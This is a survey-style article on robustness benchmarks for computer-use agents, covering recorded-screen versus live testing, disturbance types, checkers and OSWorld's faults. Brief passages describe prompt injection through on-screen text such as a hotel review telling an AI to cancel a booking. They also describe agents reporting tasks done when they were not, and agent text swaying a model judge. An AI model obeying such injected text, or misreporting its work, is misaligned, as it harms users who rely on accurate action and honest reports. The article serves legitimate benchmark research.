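# Benchmarks for the robustness of computer-use agents: recorded screens and live environments

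## What computer-use agents do and what a robustness test measures

A computer-use agent, or GUI agent, is an AI system that follows instructions in ordinary language to complete tasks on a phone, desktop or website through the graphical interface. It reads the screen, then clicks, types, swipes or scrolls as a person would. Anthropic and Google both offer models that can do this, and research groups have published many more agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) classified 87 of them. Because these agents work mainly through screens made for people, they face the same problems people do, such as permission dialogs, slow pages and buttons that move after an update.

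A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks for computer-use agents use screens with nothing to obstruct the task. A robustness benchmark measures how much of its success rate an agent keeps when something unexpected happens on the screen. Researchers measure this either on stored screenshots or in running software that responds to the agent, and that choice determines much of what they can conclude from the result.

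### The agent loop

Suppose a user tells an agent that operates a phone to move a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday. The agent works from pictures of the screen and cannot see the hotel's records. It gets a picture of the home screen and chooses to tap the hotel app's icon. A control program performs the tap and returns a picture of the app's front page, which the agent uses to pick its next action. It opens the list of trips, then the booking, then the date picker, chooses Saturday and confirms. After perhaps eight or ten rounds, it declares the task finished.

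Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models breaks the loop into four steps: send the instruction with a screenshot, receive a proposed action, execute it, and capture the new screen. The model returns an action such as "click at x = 450, y = 120", with a short statement of intent. The coordinates are on a grid that runs from 0 to 1000 in each direction, and the developer's code converts them to pixels and executes the action. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for Claude's equivalent feature, coordinates are screenshot pixels, and the model may return several actions at once, such as click, type and take a screenshot. The control program should run them in order and stop at the first failure. Anthropic's sample code also ends the loop after ten rounds by default, so that a stuck agent does not keep running up costs.

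The agent must tell from the next screenshot whether its last action had any effect. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to check after every step. In the hotel example, the tap on "Confirm" doesn't register, but the agent still reports that the booking has been moved.

Besides a screenshot, an agent can be given the accessibility tree, a structured list of the elements on the screen that the operating system keeps. The list might contain an entry for a button labeled "Change dates". Both views are available in two widely used test environments, OSWorld for desktops (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and AndroidWorld for phones (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024).

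Whichever view it uses, the agent must turn an intention such as "click the submit button" into a click at particular coordinates or a reference to a particular element. This step is called grounding. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of interface noise, distinguishes agents that predict coordinates from agents that first pick an element. If an update moves the "Change dates" button down the screen, an agent that picks elements still finds it by its label, while one that predicts coordinates has to locate it again. If the developer never labelled the button, the agent that predicts coordinates has the advantage.

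Sager and colleagues favor screenshots because accessibility trees on Windows are often incomplete and because they suspect that agents trained on structured text learn shortcuts that fail in other applications. There is little direct evidence on the question. *RealGUINoise* compared seven agents and found that neither structured input nor the type of grounding alone explained which ones were robust. The agents also differed in so many other ways that the comparison can show associations at best.

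### States, actions and three places to disturb them

Most papers in the field describe the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step on incomplete information. It has five parts:

- *S*, the states: everything true of the phone and the services behind it at one moment, including the booking record on the hotel's server.
- *O*, the observations: the part of the state that reaches the agent, such as a screenshot.
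- *A*, the actions: tap, type, swipe, wait, declare the task finished.
- *T*, the transition function, which fixes what state follows when the agent takes an action.
- *R*, the success function, which gives a score between 0 and 1 for achieving the goal.

Xie and colleagues write *T* with a single outcome for each state and action. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, make it a probability distribution, which is the safer assumption for anything with a network connection. Writing *V* for the process that turns a state into an observation, one clean step is:

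s′ ~ T(s, a),  o′ = V(s′)

In words: action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′*, drawn from the outcomes that *T* allows, and the agent observes *o′*. Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, a phone benchmark built on AndroidWorld, disturb this step in three places. In slightly simplified notation:

s′ ~ T*(s, D(a)),  o′ = V*(s′)

*V\** changes what the agent sees, for example through larger text, dark colours, a rotated screen or a different date format, but leaves the booking and the app's behaviour alone. *T\** changes what happens next in the environment, so that a tap on the booking might bring up a request to rate the app. *D* acts between the agent's choice of an action and its execution, so that a tap on "Confirm" might be lost or arrive a second and a half late. *R* stays the same. Because the clean and disturbed runs have the same goal and checker, a drop in the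 score is evidence about the agent, provided that the task is still solvable. If the network never comes back, the agent cannot move the booking, and the test can sensibly reward it only for noticing the problem and stopping.

The three faults can look identical to the agent. When the date picker fails to open, the tap may have been lost, the app may be slow, or the picker may be open behind a half-loaded screen. The tester who injected the fault knows which it was, and can use the notation to attribute the failure to one part of the loop.

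Papers classify disturbances differently. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a desktop benchmark, counts a suddenly minimised window as a disturbance to the transition, while Liu, Da and colleagues count a sudden return to the home screen as a disturbance to the action. *AgentHijack* also has a category for faults in the environment's state, such as a missing network connection or a demand to log in. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which covers agents that call software tools, an "action" disturbance adds a misleading tool to the list the agent can choose from and leaves the action itself unchanged. An "action robustness" score in one paper therefore can't be used to predict the score of the same name in another.

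### The parts of a benchmark

To turn the hotel task into a test, someone has to specify an instruction, a starting state, an environment, a step limit and a checker.

Setting up a task's starting state takes more work than writing its instruction. Rawles and colleagues run every AndroidWorld task on the same emulated Pixel 6 with fixed app versions, and they reset its clock to 15:34 on October 15th, 2023, because a task that mentions "Saturday" would otherwise change meaning depending on the day it was run. Each task has its own set-up and clean-up code. A random seed determines details such as names and dates, so one template produces many different tasks. OSWorld starts from a snapshot of a virtual machine, then downloads files and opens windows to imitate work in progress, because people often ask for help partway through a task.

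The checker implements the success function. For the hotel task, it could check that the app's database has a booking on Saturday and none on Friday, regardless of the steps the agent took. AndroidWorld checks many of its tasks this way. Writing checkers takes considerable work, and Xie and colleagues needed 134 different checking functions for OSWorld's 369 tasks. In OSWorld, an agent also gets credit for correctly declaring a task impossible.

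The step limit can decide a robustness result, because dismissing a dialog takes a step or two. AndroidWorld typically allows twice the number of steps a person needs, while Liu, Da and colleagues allow twenty times that number in both clean and disturbed runs, to leave room for interruptions and recovery. Under the tighter limit, an agent that handles every pop-up correctly but slowly could fail.

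### From recordings to live websites

A recorded-screen test presents stored screenshots to the agent and compares the action it proposes with annotated answers. Papers also call this kind of test static or offline. A live environment is a running emulator, virtual machine or website that responds to what the agent does. Papers also call it dynamic, interactive or online. Several kinds of test fall between these two.

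| Degree | What the agent's action changes | In the hotel task |
|---|---|---|
| Single-path recording | Nothing; one answer per screen counts as correct | Only a tap on "My trips" counts, because the annotator tapped there |
| Recording with several accepted actions | Nothing, but other valid answers count too | Typing the hotel's name into the search bar also counts |
| Resettable emulator | A working copy of the app, which returns to the same start for each run | Any route counts if the dates end up right |
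| Emulator with injected events | The same, with disturbances that the tester times | A rating prompt opens at step four |
| Environment that changes by itself | The app, which also moves on between the agent's actions | A "last room" notice appears and vanishes before the next screenshot |
| Live website | A real service | The hotel charges a fee for the change |

A recording of a single path leaves out other correct ways to complete a task on a phone. *MobiBench* (Im, Jo and colleagues, 2025) annotated 508 tasks, such as "Book a hotel in New York", and found an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen. The benchmark accepts any of these actions, but it always shows the next screen from the original recording and rewrites the agent's history as if the agent had taken the recorded action. For example, if the agent types into the search bar where the recording has a tap, it next sees the page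 that the tap opened, and its history lists the tap instead of the typing. This makes every run repeatable, but the agent's actions don't affect which screen comes next. A correct route that nobody annotated also still counts as a failure, a limitation that *MobiAgent* (2025) acknowledges for its own replayed recordings.

*ColorBench* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) falls between recorded screens and a live environment. It links recorded phone screens into a graph in which each action leads from one screen to another, so a wrong tap brings up the wrong screen and the agent can go back. Each of its 175 tasks has at least two correct routes and several typical wrong ones. The agent can still reach only the screens that someone has recorded.

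The position along this scale determines what a tester can disturb. In a recording, a tester can easily alter the view by editing the picture, but can add a dialog only as a picture. The test can then show whether the agent picks the right button, but not whether it returns to the hotel booking afterwards. An emulator allows all three kinds of disturbance and can repeat each one at the same step for every agent.

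When pop-ups are injected into an emulator, the evidence usually stays on the screen until the agent takes its next screenshot. In *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that real events often appear and disappear between two screenshots. In one of their 149 desktop tasks, a cache error appears briefly with a "Refresh" button, and agents that miss it keep clicking "Login". Sager and colleagues likewise found that research on these agents commonly assumes the screen does not change between actions. Tests with such brief events can still be repeatable. Liu, Pan and colleagues store their web pages locally so that the same things happen in each run.

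Disturbances occur naturally on a live website, but testers cannot reproduce them exactly. Im and colleagues point out that app updates silently break checkers. Advertisements and cached data also vary between runs. Song and colleagues add that testing with real accounts risks unintended payments, deleted data and leaked personal details.

The labels "offline" and "online" are unreliable even within a single paper. The comparison table in Liu, Pan and colleagues lists AndroidWorld as offline, but their text counts it among the online environments. Classifying a benchmark by what happens after the agent acts is more reliable than going by its label.

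### Three questions under one word

"Robustness" can refer to three different questions, and an agent may do well on one and badly on another.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "robustness" to mean whether an agent copes with accidents. It includes failing tools, harmless format changes and reworded instructions, but excludes attacks.

A robustness test can measure whether an agent resists hostile content, such as a hotel review that tells any AI reading it to cancel the booking. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows on-screen commands that conflict with the user's, despite training against this and an automatic scan of screenshots. Average results are less informative for attacks than for accidents, because pop-ups appear at some natural rate, while an attacker can keep trying until something works.

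Rabanser and colleagues separately measure consistency, which is whether an agent succeeds again when nothing has changed. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that some agents now solve more OSWorld tasks than the human baseline, but they also show how much results can vary between runs. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. This variation makes it harder to tell whether an accident caused a failure. If the agent moves the booking on a clean run and fails when a rating prompt appears, the prompt may be to blame, or the agent may have failed on that run anyway.

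A paper's title is a poor guide to what it tests. The nine disturbances in *AgentHijack*, among them pop-ups, subtitles and accidental touches, involve no attacker, despite the title. Sun and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" only for how agents behave when the task itself is high-risk, for instance illegal. Other papers call accidental disturbances "adversarial", so it helps to read the list of disturbances before comparing scores. Some disturbances are hard to classify as accidental or hostile. An advertisement for a free trial is accidental for the agent, because its designer wanted human customers. A consent sheet that hides the "refuse" button is closer to hostile content, whoever the designer had in mind.

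## Testing on recorded screens

The simplest environment for testing an agent is a set of stored screenshots, which requires no emulator, user accounts or server. Many of the field's largest datasets consist of such recordings, and several research groups have added pop-ups, advertisements and other disturbances to them.

### The replay procedure

To record the hotel task, a person moves the booking on a real phone while a program saves each screenshot together with the action that followed it. The result might be eight screenshots with one correct action each: open the hotel app, tap "My trips", tap the booking, and so on. The test repeats the same cycle for every screenshot:

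1. The test program gives the agent the instruction, the current screenshot and a list of the actions so far.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A matching rule compares the proposal with the recorded action.
4. The program shows the next recorded screenshot, whatever the agent proposed.

The matching rule has to tolerate some imprecision, because people rarely tap exactly the same pixel. *GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a click as correct if it lands inside the rectangle around the recorded element. It also requires the right type of action and the right content, such as the text to type. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows a click to miss by up to 50 pixels and accepts text that roughly matches. Step accuracy is the share of steps that pass the rule. A task usually counts as completed only if every step passes.

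Some papers also report how often the agent picked the right type of action, regardless of where it clicked. On short phone tasks in *Mobile-Bench-v2* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the agent UI-TARS-72B chose the right type of action, such as a click, 94.3% of the time, but the right action, such as a click on the correct element, only 64.2% of the time.

Testing on recorded screens began with a few datasets that later benchmarks still borrow from. Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites. According to Yang and colleagues, its creators selected the sites, proposed tasks with some help from ChatGPT, demonstrated each task and checked the demonstrations. Android in the Wild applied the method to phones on a much larger scale, with about 510,000 screenshots. AndroidControl is another collection of recorded phone tasks. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a phone benchmark that injects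 interruptions into running apps, cites AndroidControl as a test too clean to show how agents cope with interruptions. ScreenSpot has no tasks and measures only grounding. Each of its roughly 1,200 instructions is paired with one screenshot and one target.

### Wrongly failed and wrongly forgiven

Under the matching rule, an agent fails if it finds the booking through the search bar when the annotator tapped "My trips". Im and colleagues report an average of 2.95 valid actions per screen and infer that a single-path recording has up to a 66% chance of penalizing a valid action. That figure is 1 − 1/2.95, the chance for an agent that picks among the valid actions at random. Agents and annotators probably both favor the most obvious button, so the real rate should be lower.

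The choice of rule still has a large effect on scores. In tests by Im and colleagues, an agent built on GPT-4.1 completed 42.72% of tasks when any valid action counted and 27.36% when only the recorded action did. With the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 32.68% and 23.03%. For GPT-4.1, changing the scoring rule made a bigger difference than switching to the smaller model. Both models are now old, but their age doesn't affect this comparison.

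In a recording, a mistake also has no effect on the next screen. If the agent taps "Offers" instead of "My trips", it still sees the list of trips, whereas a real phone would show it a page of discounts. The agent can then match the other seven steps and finish with a step accuracy of 88%. On a real phone, it might have kept browsing the discounts until it ran out of steps. Chen and colleagues compare this to teacher forcing, a way of training language models in which the model always receives the correct previous word, even after predicting a wrong one.

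Supplying the next screen can also make an agent look worse than it is. MobiBench and GUI-Robust both count a task as failed after a single wrong action, but an agent in a live environment could notice that it was on the discounts page, press "back" and still move the booking. The test never measures recovery, because step accuracy doesn't show when an agent would have needed to recover and the strict task score gives no credit for doing so.

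The testing method can change which agent scores higher. Xu and colleagues compared two programs that turn a general model into a phone agent. AppAgent-v1 uses a single agent, while Mobile-Agent-v2 divides the work among several and checks whether each new screen matches the expected result. With GPT-4o in ordinary replay, AppAgent-v1 completed 18.5% of short tasks and Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 13.5%. When the agents moved through a network of recorded screens, where a wrong action had consequences, Mobile-Agent-v2 led by 25.6% to 19.8%. The researchers attribute this to its checking of each screen, which is plausible because checking has little value in ordinary replay, where the next screen is always right. But with another model, Qwen2-VL-72B, AppAgent-v1 led on short tasks under both methods.

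### From step accuracy to task success

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability

P(task) = pⁿ

If every step must be correct and errors are independent, an agent that chooses the right action on 95% of single screens would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). At 90% step accuracy, it would complete about 35%. To complete 90% of the tasks, it would need a step accuracy of about 99%.

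This calculation is a useful warning, but it predicts real results badly. The best GPT-4.1 configuration in MobiBench had a step accuracy of 81.06%, and the tasks averaged 8.21 steps. The calculation predicts that the agent would complete about 18% of the tasks (0.8106^8.21 ≈ 0.18), but it completed 42.72%.

Part of the gap comes from averaging over tasks of different lengths. Of the benchmark's 508 tasks, 143 take at most four steps, 261 take five to eleven, and 104 take twelve or more. If the tasks in these groups took exactly 3, 8 and 16 steps, which gives almost the right average length, then at 81.06% per step the agent would complete 53% of the short tasks, 19% of the medium ones and 3% of the long ones, or 25% overall. The short tasks raise the average more than the long ones lower it, because the completion rate for medium tasks is already low.

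Most of the remaining gap probably comes from errors clustering in the same tasks. An agent that misunderstands an app tends to get several steps wrong in one task, but these count as only one failed task. If an agent gets 50 steps wrong across 100 tasks of ten steps each, its step accuracy is 95%. Its task success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if every error is in a different task, to 95%, if all the errors are in the same five tasks.

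In MobiBench, the agent chose the wrong action on 18.94% of 4,173 screenshots, or about 790 times. It failed about 291 tasks, so it averaged 2.7 errors per failed task.

Errors can also be concentrated in a step that every task contains, where they can make every task fail. Im and colleagues found this in small models trained specifically for phone screens. GUI-OWL 7B got 61.30% of steps right but completed no tasks. Its errors were concentrated in two actions, opening the app at the start and declaring the task finished at the end. When the researchers excluded those two actions from the scoring, step accuracy rose only to 69.02%, but task success rose from zero to 36.22%. They suspect the models had too little practice with these actions, which each occur once per task in the training data, while clicks occur many times.

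An agent that can't tell when it has finished may still have moved the booking as asked, but an agent that picks the wrong date has not. A user would want to know about both problems, and neither step accuracy nor task success rate separates them, so a recorded-screen test is much more informative when it breaks errors down by type of action.

### Accepting more than one route

Im and colleagues built MobiBench to stop penalizing valid alternatives without recording every possible route. They took tasks from four existing datasets and kept each original recording as the default route. They then asked two language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to list, for each screen, every action that could reasonably advance the task. Annotators removed bad suggestions and added missing ones. Three annotators then checked each step independently and decided by majority vote which actions to accept.

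Pilot studies determined the order of these stages. The 27 non-expert annotators found it hard to choose one best action or to list alternatives from scratch, but they were good at spotting wrong entries in a list. The finished dataset has 12,339 accepted actions for 66 apps.

Annotating actions takes far less work than recording routes, because the number of routes multiplies with each step. A task with three valid actions at each of five steps could have up to 243 routes. Im and colleagues had to visit 991 pages to annotate the tasks they took from AndroidWorld, and they estimate that recording all valid routes would have required about 6,533.

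Testing on recorded screens relies on the assumption that an agent which picks a valid action on every screen would also have completed the task. This is not always true. Annotators tend to record the shortest route, and the test always returns the agent to it. If the agent starts scrolling through years of old bookings instead of searching, the scrolling may count as valid, and the next screen will still show the search result. Im and colleagues found that the benchmark overestimates success on crowded screens for this reason. The accepted actions may also suit some models better than others, since language models suggested many of them.

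A task graph such as ColorBench, with screens as nodes and actions as edges, removes this shortcut because the agent's own action determines the next screen. In ColorBench, Song and colleagues also store several versions of a page in one node when they differ only in details such as the recommended products, so the agent may see a different version on each visit but still be at the same node.

ElderBench uses task graphs for apps that would be risky or unstable to test live. Zhan and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 59 to 84 in China and collected 249 requests for help with their phones, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." They assigned 119 of these to recorded testing, in apps for payment, messaging, ride-hailing, shopping and travel. Annotators carried out each task on a physical phone in several ways, saving the screenshot, the interface structure and the action at each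 step. The researchers then built the graphs by merging recordings wherever they reached the same screen, identified by its text, components and app. An agent succeeds if its actions follow recorded edges to the final node and it then declares the task finished.

If the agent taps a button that would have worked but that no annotator used, the graph has no edge for it to follow. This may help explain why agents scored much lower on ElderBench's graphs than in its live tests. Qwen3-VL-Plus, for example, completed 76.15% of the live tasks and 15.97% of the recorded ones. Zhan and colleagues warn that the two sets contain different tasks and apps, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from the graphs.

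Automatic exploration can make a graph much larger. *SMAN-Bench* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Mobile3M, a collection of about 3.1 million pages that a program recorded while exploring 49 popular apps. The program explored without assigned tasks, so the researchers picked paths through the graph and had language models write instructions to fit them, which produced about 12,800 tasks.

They score partial progress using key screens that any correct route must pass through. For a request to buy a particular laptop, these are the screens where the agent selects the model, the memory and the color. Even three million pages can't include the results of every possible search, so the agent may search only for terms in a prepared list, and any other search counts as invalid.

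### Adding disturbances to recordings

*Caution for the Environment* (2024) tested models on screens with pop-up boxes, recommendations and chat messages, and distinguished two kinds of harm. A pop-up covers the screen and makes the correct action unavailable, while a chat message leaves the correct action available but draws attention to a wrong one. Asking the models to reason in writing before acting helped them perceive what was on the screen, but also made them easier to distract.

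GUI-Robust is a larger attempt to cover the accidents of everyday use. It has 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and Windows applications, with seven types of anomaly:

- an action that has no effect
- an unexpected login page
- a captcha
- an advertisement
- a cookie notice
- a page that keeps loading
- a lost network connection

Yang and colleagues found these anomalies in recordings of volunteers using familiar sites and programs, so people really ran into them. Software captured the volunteers' clicks, a language model then wrote the task descriptions, and annotators corrected them. Reviewing 100 tasks took ten annotators 7.8 minutes, compared with about 150 minutes for designing and recording them by hand. The dataset also adds two actions that agents can use when something goes wrong, waiting and asking a human to step in.

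Chen and colleagues object that fewer than 4% of the cases in GUI-Robust contain an anomaly. The figure is correct (200 of 5,318, or 3.8%), but it matters less than it seems because Yang and colleagues score 197 of the abnormal tasks separately from the normal ones. The more practical limit is that these 197 tasks cover seven types of anomaly, an average of 28 per type, which is too few to compare, say, captchas and cookie notices precisely.

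A more serious problem is that the normal and abnormal scores come from different tasks. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of the 302 normal tasks and 4.73% of the abnormal ones. Some of that drop may come from the anomalies and some from harder tasks, but the dataset has no versions of the abnormal tasks without the anomalies, so the two effects can't be separated. The task scores of general-purpose models are almost no use for judging robustness. GPT-4o completed 0.33% of the normal tasks and none of the abnormal ones, because it could rarely click in the right place on any screen.

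The step scores are more useful. UI-TARS clicked in the right place about as often in abnormal tasks (61.77%) as in normal ones (62.33%), but it chose the right action less often (28.88% against 35.36%). It seems to have had more trouble deciding what to do about an anomaly than finding things on the screen. In one task, a login page appeared on the website 58.com, and the agent proposed clicking the link to 58.com again. Yang and colleagues note that this would have led to an endless loop, though the loop could not start in the recording.

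A paired test avoids the problem of mismatched tasks. Xu and colleagues made one by inserting an advertisement into recordings from a cleaned-up subset of Android in the Wild. Each altered recording contains one ad, drawn from a pool of more than 150, which covers the button that the agent needs. *Mobile-Bench-v2*, where Xu and colleagues first described these data, has results for two small models:

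| Model | Step accuracy, clean | Step accuracy, with ads | Accuracy on the ad itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 46.9% | 43.9% | 17.4% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 48.6% | 45.1% | 21.7% |

Both models failed on about four ads in five, but their overall scores fell by only three points because the ad is one step among eight or nine. That step alone is enough to account for nearly the whole drop, so performance on the other steps barely changed. This is expected, since the recording continued to the next screen whether or not the agent had dealt with the ad. On a real phone, where the ad would block the task, the same failure rate would have stopped the agents from completing most of the tasks.

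The researchers also recorded 100 tasks in 20 apps full of real advertisements, with at least five disturbed steps in each task. UI-TARS-72B, the strongest agent they tried, completed 7% of these, compared with 24% of the longer tasks in ordinary apps. The disturbed tasks were longer still, averaging 12.74 steps against 8.21, and came from different apps. Step accuracy fell only from 63.5% to 59.8%, so the extra length may explain much of the difference in task success. Some of the ads in these apps close by themselves after a countdown, and a still picture can't reproduce a late tap landing on whatever is underneath.

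*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) alters the web page itself. It uses 390 single steps from Mind2Web, which stores complete copies of its web pages as well as screenshots, so the researchers could open each page in a browser, change it and take a new screenshot. They made three altered versions of every page: one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with a different visual style and the buttons in shuffled order. They checked every screenshot by hand and kept a step only if all four versions, including the original, still had one clear target.

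They also varied the instruction. A direct instruction names the target ("Click on 'Submit' button"), while a spatial one describes where it is ("Click on the button above 'Email'"). They tested three models with seven billion parameters that all descend from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and differ only in their later training. Accuracy here is the share of clicks that landed on the target:

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Spatial, original page | Spatial, 70% zoom |
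|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |

The paper's headline result, a drop of 27 to 56 percentage points, comes entirely from the spatial instructions. The page didn't change in that comparison, so it measures how well the models understand descriptions of position and gives little evidence of how they handle a changed interface. Zooming out lowered scores by three to eight points. Smaller text had no clear effect on average.

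Wang and colleagues argue that zooming hurts performance because models memorize where things usually are on a page. They observed models clicking where the target had been before the zoom. Smaller targets are also a simpler explanation for some of the loss. At 70% zoom, an element covers about half its former area, so an equally imprecise click is more likely to miss it.

After restyling, average accuracy barely changed, but 14.9% of the individual outcomes did, with 378 clicks going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. The average alone would make restyling look harmless, but a redesign that changes which buttons an agent can find is a real problem for someone who relies on it to press the same button every morning. However, one can't attribute all of these changes to the new style without knowing how often the same model changes its answer on an identical page.

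Training on disturbed recordings has had mixed results. Xu and colleagues trained their two small models on recordings with inserted ads, and the models then handled 96% to 100% of the ad steps correctly. Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on up to 25,000 altered web pages, which made it slightly worse, including on ordinary pages. These results are compatible because dismissing an ad is a narrow skill and the test ads resembled the training ads, while coping with any zoom or style requires a more general skill. Wang and colleagues also adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters, so training more of them might have worked better.

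### Where recordings are the better tool

Testing on recorded screens is faster and simpler than testing live. Im and colleagues found live testing about five times slower, and replay has no apps to reset or accounts to protect. Wang and colleagues needed 18,720 predictions to test three models with two kinds of instruction, four versions of each page and two reasoning settings, which would be a burden in a live environment.

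Tests on recorded screens are also exactly repeatable. Every model receives the same pixels, so a difference between two conditions can't come from an app update or a slow server. A single-screen test has no earlier steps, so a miss can't come from an earlier mistake. This makes recordings well suited to studying perception errors, such as clicking a label instead of the field next to it. Wang and colleagues could even separate cases where a model misinterpreted "above" from cases where it named the right element in its reasoning but gave the wrong coordinates.

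Having a correct answer for every screen also lets researchers measure what one part of an agent contributes. Im and colleagues added a common safeguard to their GPT-4.1 agent, a step in which the model reviews its proposed action before carrying it out. Task success fell from 42.72% to 38.19%, and the researchers could use the labels to find out why. Only about half of the actions the reviewer flagged were wrong. The reviews led the agent to correct 80 mistakes, but also to replace 127 correct actions with wrong ones. These changes would have been much harder to count in a live run, because the first changed action would have put the two versions of the agent on different screens.

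## Testing in live environments

In a live environment, the tester needs a way to reset the software to the same state before each run and a program that checks whether the agent completed the task, but no longer needs an annotated answer for every screen. The reset and the checker both take a lot of work, and both go wrong more often than readers would expect from a published score.

### Two tasks from start to finish

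In one of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the agent has to send a text message. The run has five stages:

1. The benchmark draws a random phone number and message and inserts them into the instruction.
2. It resets the emulator's clock and empties the phone's message database, so that an old message can't count as a new one.
3. The agent taps, types and scrolls until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps.
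4. The checker searches the database for a message with the right number and text.
5. Clean-up code empties the database again.

The parameters drawn at random in the first stage can change the result. Rawles and colleagues ran their own agent 20 times on each of several tasks, first with the same parameters every time and then with new ones for each run. With fixed parameters, the agent looked incapable of adding an expense or editing a note, but with varied parameters it managed both fairly often. If a benchmark had included only the fixed version of each task, its users would have wrongly concluded that the agent could do neither.

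OSWorld's tasks run on a virtual machine, usually with Ubuntu Linux. In one of them, a user complains that the cells of a spreadsheet are too big to click and asks the agent to zoom out a little:

1. The control program restores a snapshot of the virtual machine.
2. It fetches the spreadsheet and opens it at a zoom of 260%.
3. The agent receives screenshots and replies with short pieces of Python code that move the mouse or press keys. It can also wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible.
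4. When the agent stops, the control program prepares the evidence, for example by saving an open file.
5. One function retrieves the evidence from the virtual machine and another compares it with the goal. In this task, it tests whether the zoom level has gone down.

Xie and colleagues stopped their agents after 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks. Later results suggest that the limit strongly affects scores. XLANG Lab, which maintains OSWorld, reported in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on how many steps it was allowed.

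OSWorld uses scripts to build its 302 starting states from a shared snapshot, because a separate snapshot for each task would take up gigabytes. This makes the starting state depend on timing. For one task, the set-up script pressed the "down" key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line of a document, which only works if the word processor has finished loading. XLANG Lab found that several tasks had started from the wrong state because of problems like this. A failure caused by the wrong starting state would lower the agent's score.

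### Judging the result instead of the route

Neither checker evaluates how the agent reached the result. An agent can start the text message from the contacts app, open the wrong conversation, go back, mistype the number and correct it, and still pass. This is especially useful in a robustness test, because a disturbance often forces a detour, and an agent that recovers still gets full credit.

A state check can miss an agent's mistakes because it covers only the part of the state that its designer thought of. In its published outline, the text-message checker looks only for a matching message, so an agent that also sent the text to a second person would apparently pass. For the hotel task, a checker that looked only for a Saturday booking would also pass an agent that had left the Friday booking in place or paid for a better room.

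Some tasks award partial credit. In an AndroidWorld task where the agent must write a note and then text it to someone, the note and the message each count for half the score. OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark with much longer tasks, grades each task against many weighted checkpoints, according to the research group Epoch AI.

Benchmarks also differ in when they check whether a task is done. D-GARA, the phone benchmark by Chen and colleagues, checks the screen after every action and counts the task as solved as soon as the screen matches the goal. They chose this method because small models often fail to report that they have finished, while larger ones sometimes report success too early. An agent that reaches the goal therefore passes even if it doesn't know when to stop or would have undone its work later.

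### What a checker can read

The most dependable checkers read the data the app itself uses. AndroidWorld does this through the Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool with access to the phone's files, databases and settings. OSWorld's checkers read documents, browser cookies and program settings. Xie and colleagues sometimes had to reverse-engineer a program to get at its data. When the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the checker looks up the current value on the web at the end of the run.

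Researchers usually can't read a commercial app's database, so they write rules about what is on the screen. When the task is to like a video, D-GARA's rule checks whether a particular element has the value "Liked". To write such a rule, a person completes the task once, saves the structure of the final screen and picks out a stable sign of success. The same rule works for every "like" task in that app. But what the screen shows can differ from the data on the server. In the hotel task, the app might show "Saturday" before the hotel's server has accepted the change. As a safeguard, Chen and colleagues have people review all automatic verdicts.

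Human review is slow, and reviewers don't always agree. Im and colleagues had three people judge complete runs of one agent on AndroidWorld's tasks. The judges agreed 93.01% of the time, and AndroidWorld's checkers matched the human verdict 94.90% of the time. By that standard, the checkers have little room to improve, although runs from one agent can't expose every fault in them.

A language model can judge a run on any website without special code. WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on real websites, relies entirely on GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, to decide from screenshots whether the agent succeeded. The judge has no access to the site's records, so it can only infer from the final pages whether a form went through. Text written by the agent can also sway the verdict. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists this among eight recurring flaws in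 agent benchmarks, but reports that it was less severe in practice than several others.

### Faults in OSWorld

OSWorld has had more public scrutiny than any other benchmark discussed here, and its history shows how hard it is to write good checkers. The team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before releasing it in April 2024. In the following 15 months, companies and research groups reported about 300 problems, and about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. XLANG Lab released the corrected version in July 2025 as OSWorld-Verified.

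Epoch AI audited a later version of the benchmark and still found serious errors in about 10% of its 361 tasks, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. One reviewer inspected every task, a second reviewed a random sample, and most of the published percentages count only what both agreed on. The first three faults below come from this audit and the last two from XLANG Lab's revision.

| Task | Fault | Effect |
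|---|---|---|
| Zoom out a little in a spreadsheet | Any lower zoom counts, even an unreadable 10% | Wrong result passes |
| Show rental cars in Boston from the 10th to the 11th | The checker also requires a time of noon on both days, which the user never mentioned | Right result fails |
| Calculate a price from a table | The stored answer is 24.93, but the auditors calculated 25.27 | Right result fails |
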